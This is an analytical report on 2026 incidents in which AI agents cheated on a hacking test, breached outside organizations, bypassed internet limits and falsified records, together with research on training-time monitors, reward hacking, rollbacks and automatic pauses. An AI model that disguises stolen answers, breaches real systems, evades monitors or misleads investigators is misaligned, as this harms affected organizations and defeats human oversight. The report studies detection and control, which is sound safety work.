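METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they began looking for ways to make stolen answers look like their own work. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

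As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The accounts overlap, since *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' other stated reasons. METR's evidence is more detailed, but it consists of the agents' written reasoning, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

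According to both accounts, the cheating arose from tasks that could not be solved honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

### Incidents at other companies and in other months

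OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review transcripts of its own hacking tests. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic suspended all such tests the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By 24 July the company had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the breaches either.

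Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and it took about a day to find the breaches once it looked. Fortune (2026) reports that it reviewed more than 141,000 runs. Random checks would have been a poor substitute for this full search. If each breach occurred in a single run, a reviewer would have had to read about 89,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered nonpublic areas of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* dates the incident to 18 June and says OpenAI notified the government. Officials were not aware of any access to personal Medicare information.

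In another OpenAI incident, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not allowed to reach. This happened on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September, so detection took at most five days.

An older case comes from the training of ROME, a coding agent built by researchers at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first sign of the problem was a set of cloud firewall alerts, while the training curves had not shown it. The team initially suspected an ordinary security fault. After the alerts recurred across several runs, the researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that the agent's own actions had triggered the alerts.

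| Incident | First action | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 13 July (Hugging Face); from 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April 2026 (earliest) | 23–24 July | Tests suspended 23 July | 27 July to those affected; 30 July to the public |
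| Medicare statistics site | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| ROME | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | December 2025 |

How quickly a company discloses an incident is a poor guide to how quickly the company detected it. Anthropic disclosed its breaches within a week of finding them, but by then more than three months may have passed since the first one. Hugging Face also took only a few days to disclose its incident, which was less than a week old at the time.

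Most incidents whose means of detection is known were found through a security alarm, a breakdown or another company's announcement. OpenAI's three alerts concerned unusual network activity, an outage and unusual use of internal accounts. None came from a measure of training progress, which is unsurprising because the score had sometimes favored the behavior. In one training task, an agent received a positive reward for copying the program it was supposed to recreate.

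### Pauses of two days, two weeks and longer

OpenAI's first stop lasted about two days, from 5 to 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The company had repaired the shared service but had not addressed the agents' tendency to misuse it.

The second stop went further but took longer to complete. OpenAI fully blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that all work with the experimental family of models had stopped. On 25 July it ended training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

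OpenAI also paused training not directly related to the attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). The large run therefore began 40 days after the 19 July alert. Axios reported on 26 August in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was also delaying the release of Astra, its next model.

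The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records a temporary halt in training at Anthropic as well. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted hacking tests run by outside partners.

The incident of 20 September led to a broader pause, with OpenAI saying it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date but said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the September incident may not have been the only reason.

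These pauses show that AI companies can stop for weeks at great expense, which was not obvious beforehand. But they came after damage to someone else's systems or an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI's two-day stop in early July, when it knew only about trouble inside its own network, probably better indicates how long a company pauses over a near miss.

### Drift, or single attempts under poor containment?

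Anthropic's three breaches do not look like drift. Anthropic attributes them to misconfigured test environments and says that the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. Nothing suggests that a model moved toward real systems gradually, over training or earlier sessions. Correct configuration would have prevented all three breaches, regardless of how fast the models learned. The Medicare incident may be similar, but too little is known to say.

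The Hugging Face attack is a better example of drift. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from the training runs behind the experimental model and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one run, the model also probed its surroundings more often for tools it had not been given. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing on data, rose sharply. We would expect this pattern if training rewarded small departures and made larger ones more likely. According to Willison's timeline, training of the persistent model began on 11 June, when messages from earlier agents were already on the shared service for it to find.

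The evidence is limited because it comes from OpenAI's own review, in which the company searched for these behaviors after it knew what had happened. METR also did not study how the behaviors arose in training.

Poor containment clearly mattered too. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But a tendency can persist while good conditions suppress it, as it did in the programming model that Beigi and colleagues trained. Most likely, training made the agents readier to cross limits, the impossible tasks gave them a reason to, and the weak isolation let them succeed.

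It is less clear that OpenAI's staff drifted. Their decisions to let a test continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July resemble the reviews that allowed the shuttle to keep flying with damaged seals, but two decisions in ten days are too few to show a changing standard. The staff had never seen agents organize themselves and may instead have misjudged the danger.

### Incidents that nobody has found

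Anthropic might not have found its three breaches for months, or at all, without OpenAI's disclosure in July. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a hack by one of its models in the weeks after the attack. The cluster of incidents in mid-2026 therefore partly reflects when companies started looking for them. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic logs.

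The known detection times are probably too short to be typical, because the slowest cases are still missing from the record. If each incident had a 5 percent chance of discovery every week, discovery would take 20 weeks on average. But a list compiled 12 weeks after a batch of incidents would include only 46 percent of them, and their average delay would be about 6 weeks.

A search of old records distorts the figures in another way. Anthropic found an incident from April after about three months because it searched in July. A search in May would have given the same incident a lag of a few weeks, and a search in December would have given it a lag of about eight months. The lag in such cases depends on when the company decided to look, so it is almost no evidence of how hard the behavior was to see.

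Incidents that affected someone outside the company are also more likely to appear in the record. Hugging Face had its own security team and good reason to report what happened. When an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, usually only the developer can find out, and it decides whether to tell anyone. OpenAI might never have published the events of May and June if the agents had stopped there.

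## Reviews, monitors and stops built into the training run

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it found months-old breaches in about a day. A developer can log every episode of a training run, and can also pause between any two steps, copy the model, and restart from an earlier copy. Alaska Airlines could ground a plane, but it could not try a maintenance schedule on a copy of its fleet or undo the wear on a nut. These abilities are a good reason to doubt that speed alone makes training impossible to correct. But they help only if the run waits for the checks, or if the developer can undo what happens in the meantime.

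### Checks every 20 steps

The training software can stop the run after a fixed number of steps, save a checkpoint, and test the model on problems that are not used to compute the reward. The run resumes once a person or another program approves the results.

In Beigi and colleagues' programming run, warning signs appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking. At 3.8 minutes a step, the pace of the larger model that Deng and colleagues trained, 60 steps take 3.8 hours. Suppose a team checks a similar run every 20 steps, and each check has a 70 percent chance of recognizing the warning signs.

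| During a review, the run | Length of review | Steps made meanwhile | Useful checks | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Any | 0 | 3 | 3% |
| Continues | 1 hour | 16 | 2.2 | 8% |
| Continues | 2 hours | 32 | 1.4 | 21% |
| Continues | 8 hours | 126 | 0 | No useful check |

With an eight-hour review, the team reaches its verdict at least 66 steps after hacking has taken hold, however often it checks. The percentages depend on the checks failing independently, so a team should vary the test problems from one check to the next.

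Twenty reviews of eight hours each would stretch a 25-hour, 400-step training run to almost eight days, so most checks will have to be automatic, with a person called in when something looks wrong.

### Reading every episode

Deng and colleagues' runs usually produced 256 answers a step, so in this example the model produces 5,120 answers between one check and the next. No reviewer could read that many in time, but an automated monitor can read each one as it appears. The monitor may be a second language model that judges the answers, or a probe, a small program that looks for telltale patterns in the model's internal activity.

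When hacking is rare, even a fairly good monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 70 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. If 1 percent of the 5,120 answers are hacks, it flags about 36 hacks and 253 other answers, so seven out of eight alarms are false. The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag. With no hacks, the monitor would flag about 256 answers, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a total of 289 is about two standard deviations above what would be expected. A program that tracks the total could therefore get a first hint of a hack that appears in only one answer in a hundred, as long as the monitor's error rate stays the same.

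OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after the July attack. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

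If it took an hour to go from first concern to pause, the run would complete about 16 more steps at the pace used above. In the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July, it would complete about 88.

The new rule would also have required the staff on call on 27 June to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue, and the alert wasn't false. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, and the system might have ranked this one lower.

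### Going back to an earlier copy

If a team discovers hacking at step 300, it can test the saved checkpoints to find when the behavior began. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, there are 15 to search. Starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes at most four tests, provided the hack grew steadily once it appeared. The team can then restart from the last checkpoint without the hack and lose only the computing time spent since.

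Rewinding also lets the team continue the run during an eight-hour review and discard the 126 steps completed in that time if the reviewers object. This is reasonable as long as what the model did during those steps had no effect outside the run.

It may be difficult to tell which checkpoints are free of the hack. A model that rarely hacks may already have learned most of what it needs to do so, as had the model that Beigi and colleagues seemed to have corrected. Restarting from an early enough checkpoint solves this, but if the team leaves the same flawed test in place, the model will probably learn the same hack again. The model may also have written training data for other models, or scored their answers, before anyone noticed. This is how OpenAI's models passed on their habit of mentioning goblins, and rewinding one model's training run would not have removed the habit from the others.

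### Predicting when hacking will begin

A team could do much less checking if it knew roughly when to expect hacking. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking before a run starts. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

For every training problem, SimHack keeps three probabilities: that the model solves the problem, that it hacks it, and that it does something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and works out which ones the training would reinforce. It then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, since a model that learns to cheat on one may become readier to cheat on others. In simplified form, the update is

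$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds all the probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ is the batch of answers. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and $\beta$ adds new ones. The symbol $\odot$ means that each probability has its own multiplier. SimHack learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a few recorded runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onsets instead of a single number.

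The researchers fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight training setups for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. The simulator probably did better because five runs vary a lot by chance. It also ranked the eight setups from earliest to latest onset fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual order, where 1 would be perfect.

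The average looks slightly better than it should because both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight setups. Most likely no run in that setup reached the threshold, and the researchers' rule then assigns the last step of training as the onset. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is about 13 percent. For an onset near step 200, that is about 26 steps, slightly more than the interval between checks in the earlier example. A team could use such a prediction to decide when to begin checking more often, but skipping the earlier checks would be unwise.

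Some models that hacked more at the start took considerably longer to reach onset than models that hacked less. The type of hack matters as well as its frequency. In one version of the experiment, the model could see the examples that its program had to pass. At first it mostly wrote faulty programs that happened to pass them. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer at first but came to dominate. In Prime Intellect's experiment, rarer planted words did spread later, but all the words were equally easy to write and earned the same reward.

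The simulator is most useful for choosing among training plans. The ten small runs used about as much computing as three runs of the larger model, and after that a team can compare any number of plans with almost no further computing. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four ways of ordering the training problems. In real runs, the onset of hacking came 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and before onset the model also solved slightly more problems honestly. Generating more answers per problem made hacking start earlier, because the model had more chances to come across the hack.

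SimHack can warn only of hacks that are already known, because the recorded runs must contain the hack and a detector must be able to label it.

### When honest work pays better

A monitor can also change what the model learns if the training program subtracts points whenever the monitor flags an answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). The model could hack its reward in three settings: by replacing the tests for its own programs, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, and filling biographies with invented facts. Nobody had prompted it to hack or trained it on examples of hacking. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

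In the programming setting, most runs with simple penalties still ended in hacking. With the standard judge, the trained models solved 12.7 percent of the test problems once the loophole was closed, barely more than before training. With the most capable judge, they solved 19.4 percent. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, but when the penalty was heaviest and rose with the monitor's estimate of how likely hacking was, 40 percent of runs ended with models that gave almost only wrong answers.

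The size of the rewards shows why a penalty can fail even when the monitor is usually right. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. Suppose each flag costs 3 points and the monitor judges a share $a$ of answers correctly, with its errors falling at random. A hack then earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt, by a model that solves a share $p$ of the problems, earns $0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a)$. Honest work pays better only if

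$$p > 2(1-a).$$

If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and the model solves 35 percent of the problems, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25, as Wong and colleagues also report. But the two earn the same when the model solves only 20 percent of the problems, which is about where it started. If the monitor is right 70 percent of the time, the model has to solve more than 60 percent of the problems for honest attempts to earn more than hacks.

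Actual monitors did worse than simulated ones that made random errors at a similar rate. Training against a monitor can weaken it, so a team cannot rely on the accuracy it measured before training.

The same arithmetic implies that easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. The researchers mixed in simpler problems until the model could solve 49 percent at the start of training. Without any monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 percent of the runs on the easier ones. If difficulty made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the easier problems would arise by chance about 1 time in 23. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems.

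The gap might have appeared because the easy runs stopped at step 400, too early to show hacking that would start later. Wong and colleagues therefore extended those runs to 800 steps and saw only minor changes. They did not extend the hard runs, but hacking had already appeared in all of them by step 400.

Deng and colleagues, on the other hand, found that putting the easiest problems first made hacking start earlier. The two results are compatible because Wong and colleagues replaced many of the hard problems, whereas starting with the easy ones leaves the hard ones bunched together later, when few honest solutions compete with a hack. The drawback of replacing hard problems is that developers train on them because they want models that can solve them.

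In the other two settings, the researchers combined easier problems with a more sensitive alarm and a more capable judge. This cut the rate of mistaken agreement with patients by 23.2 percentage points, with no loss of performance. It cut invented facts by 86.2 points, effectively eliminating the hack. A probe did about as well as the judge in the medical setting but reduced invented facts by only 9 points. All of these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers understood.

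### Can the investigation go faster too?

A pause delays training less if the investigation is short. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could quickly find corrections for ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, and giving in to users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

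An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent.

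For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

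The comparison favors the agents because they could try a method, see its score and revise it, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so part of its lead was luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

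Even 6.4 hours is too slow if the run continues, since the 60-step warning lasts only 3.8 hours, but it is a modest delay if the run is paused. The figure also excludes the time needed to work out what has gone wrong, which is the slowest part of many investigations, because the agents started from a named failure with validated benchmarks. In July, nobody had a benchmark for agents that organize themselves on a message board, and METR's investigation of them was slow and expensive.

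*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents spot. This could happen even without sabotage, because some safety questions have no clear test of success. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure.

A milder version of the problem still occurred. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 recorded attempts, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. The monitor that read their code ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

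### Trading halts

Some stops do not wait for anyone's decision. Stock exchanges have long experience with automatic halts, which trigger when prices themselves move too far.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly found that an investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 share-index contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

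At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, though it was too short for anyone to investigate what was happening.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Buyers withdrew from many of them over the next few minutes, and some shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A market-wide halt already existed, but it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that.

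The SEC took five weeks to approve the first new rule, compared with an average of seven years for a US workplace safety standard. The rule paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013, exchanges began to replace it with price bands around each share's recent average price. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The whole market now halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent.

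The bands had a serious side effect on 24 August 2015. Prices fell steeply at the opening, and the SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. When trading in some of those shares was halted or had not yet started, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. A developer could cause similar trouble by stopping one part of a training system while other parts that rely on it keep running.

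In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the 7 percent halt triggered on four days. The index never fell as far as 13 percent on those days, but on three of them it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. An industry working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended. It found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt (the "magnet effect"). However, the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt.

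China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide halt at a 5 percent move and a full close at 7 percent. Both triggered on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to sell as soon as the market reopened.

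An automatic stop in training could trigger on the share of flagged answers, or on the gap between scores on the tests that supply the reward and scores on a more complete set. The 2010 threshold shows the risk of setting the limit too high. A run that stopped only when half the answers were hacks would stop long after a warning would have been useful. A market halt helps because people come back with new information and new orders, but a paused model resumes exactly where it left off unless someone has changed the model, the reward or its surroundings. OpenAI's two-day stop in early July had this weakness.

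### What has to happen before training continues

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The July attack came from models that OpenAI had not rated "Critical".

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a tool that AI developers have borrowed from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation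 or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of ability.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The automatic pause still depends on the system rating the alert high priority, which did not happen at Hugging Face in July.

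The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. This would protect existing records, but it would not help when an agent has made the record show the wrong command from the start, as some did in July. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

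The proposal also asks for the ability to roll a run back. The blogger thezvi praised it in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubted that following all of it would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system. He particularly wanted developers to treat an attempted breach as an incident even when the safeguards block it, much as aviation counts near misses.

OpenAI has put part of this into practice. Its August monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its more capable models. On 1 October, the company resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

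According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. A review between stages is easier to carry out than one before every continued run, but a model can change a great deal within a single stage. OpenAI says it also requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, though it set all these rules itself and can change them.

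On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.
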